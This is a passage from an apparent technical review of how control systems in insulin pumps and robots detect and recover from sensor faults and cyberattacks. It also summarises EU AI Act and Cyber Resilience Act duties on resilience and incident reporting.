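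Zhou and colleagues relaxed the last assumption in a smaller test. They used a CUSUM detector to find false sensor readings, then reconstructed the patient's condition from earlier, trusted data. The share of hazards prevented fell from 92.8 to 88.7 percent, and the share of runs with glucose below 70 mg/dL rose from 0.7 to 3.5 percent. The detector caught all the simulated attacks, so the test doesn't cover false readings that the detector would miss.

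The method would be hard to transfer to the lane-keeping car. On the test computer, *KnowSafe* took 46.5 milliseconds to make a forecast and another 54 milliseconds to plan a response. That delay is negligible for the pump, which acts every five minutes, but it would fill the car's whole 0.1-second step.

### A response based on attacks alone

*RobResilience* takes the opposite approach by starting from an intrusion detector. It estimates which of a robot's devices an attacker has compromised, then decides whether the robot can continue. Imrell and colleagues tested it on a simulated PR2, a two-armed wheeled robot, whose tasks were driving to a target and fetching a water bottle.

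The program checks whether any compromised device is essential to the task and whether the robot's estimated performance is still acceptable. If either check fails, it looks for a repair that would satisfy both. If no repair is available, it stops the robot. The performance score is

ψ = e^(−(a × essential devices compromised + b × other devices compromised))

where a and b set how much each loss matters. In one scenario, an attacker stopped both arms while the robot was driving. The arms were not essential, but with b = 0.2 the score fell to e^(−0.4) = 0.67, below the limit of 0.72, so the program stopped the robot. When it was able to restore one arm, the score returned to about 0.8 and the robot finished its task.

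In another scenario, the attacker stopped the left wheels, which were essential. The score stayed at 0.86, above the stricter limit of 0.8, but the program still stopped the robot because it had no repair for the wheels. When the program had a repair for an attack on the wheels and an arm, the robot completed its task 1.8 seconds late.

Imrell and colleagues ran eight scenarios and concluded that the program followed its formal rules in all of them. One result is unclear because their summary table lists a scenario as halted, while the text describes it as completed. The experiment also made the response easier than it would be in practice, because the detector recognised every attack and each repair removed it completely. The score comes from a count of compromised devices, with weights chosen in advance, and doesn't measure how well the robot moves.

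The scenarios included no accidental faults, and the intrusion detector is not designed to recognise them. If a wheel jammed because it was worn, the list of compromised devices would stay empty and the score would remain at 1, even though the robot could not drive properly. A system that responds only to attacks therefore needs a separate monitor for faults, or a single monitor that responds to danger whatever its cause.

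### Returning to normal control

Once the plant is safe, the system has to decide when to trust the suspect sensor or controller again. After a brief fault, it can resume using the sensor once the readings have been normal for a while, but an attacker can wait until the sensor is back in use and then attack again.

Suppose each fault or attack has a 3 percent chance of causing harm before the fallback takes over. A fault that happens once carries only that risk, but if the system returns to normal automatically after every attack, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 46 percent chance of causing harm at least once. The system can limit this risk without identifying the cause, for example by returning to normal automatically only once and requiring an inspection after that.

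Garg and colleagues allow for repeated attacks, but their method requires knowing the longest time an attack can last and the shortest gap between attacks. Maintenance records may give similar figures for faults, but an attacker can change both the length of the attacks and the gap between them.

The argument for identifying the cause is strongest here. Inspectors have to establish whether a new sensor is enough or whether someone also has to close the route an intruder used. The engineer at Maroochy had to visit the real pumping station to rule it out as the cause, and no response within a control loop could have done that.

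### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised people who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not require a running system to tell a fault from an attack.

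These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the start dates for the rules on high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the act itself lists, such as safety components in water and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 15 does not apply directly to ordinary cars, which have separate approval rules.

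The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers many other products with digital parts, but not cars or medical devices that have their own EU rules. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. A worn sensor would not normally count as either.

Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of such a vulnerability or incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a severe incident, the early warning must state whether the manufacturer suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification and must include the likely root cause.
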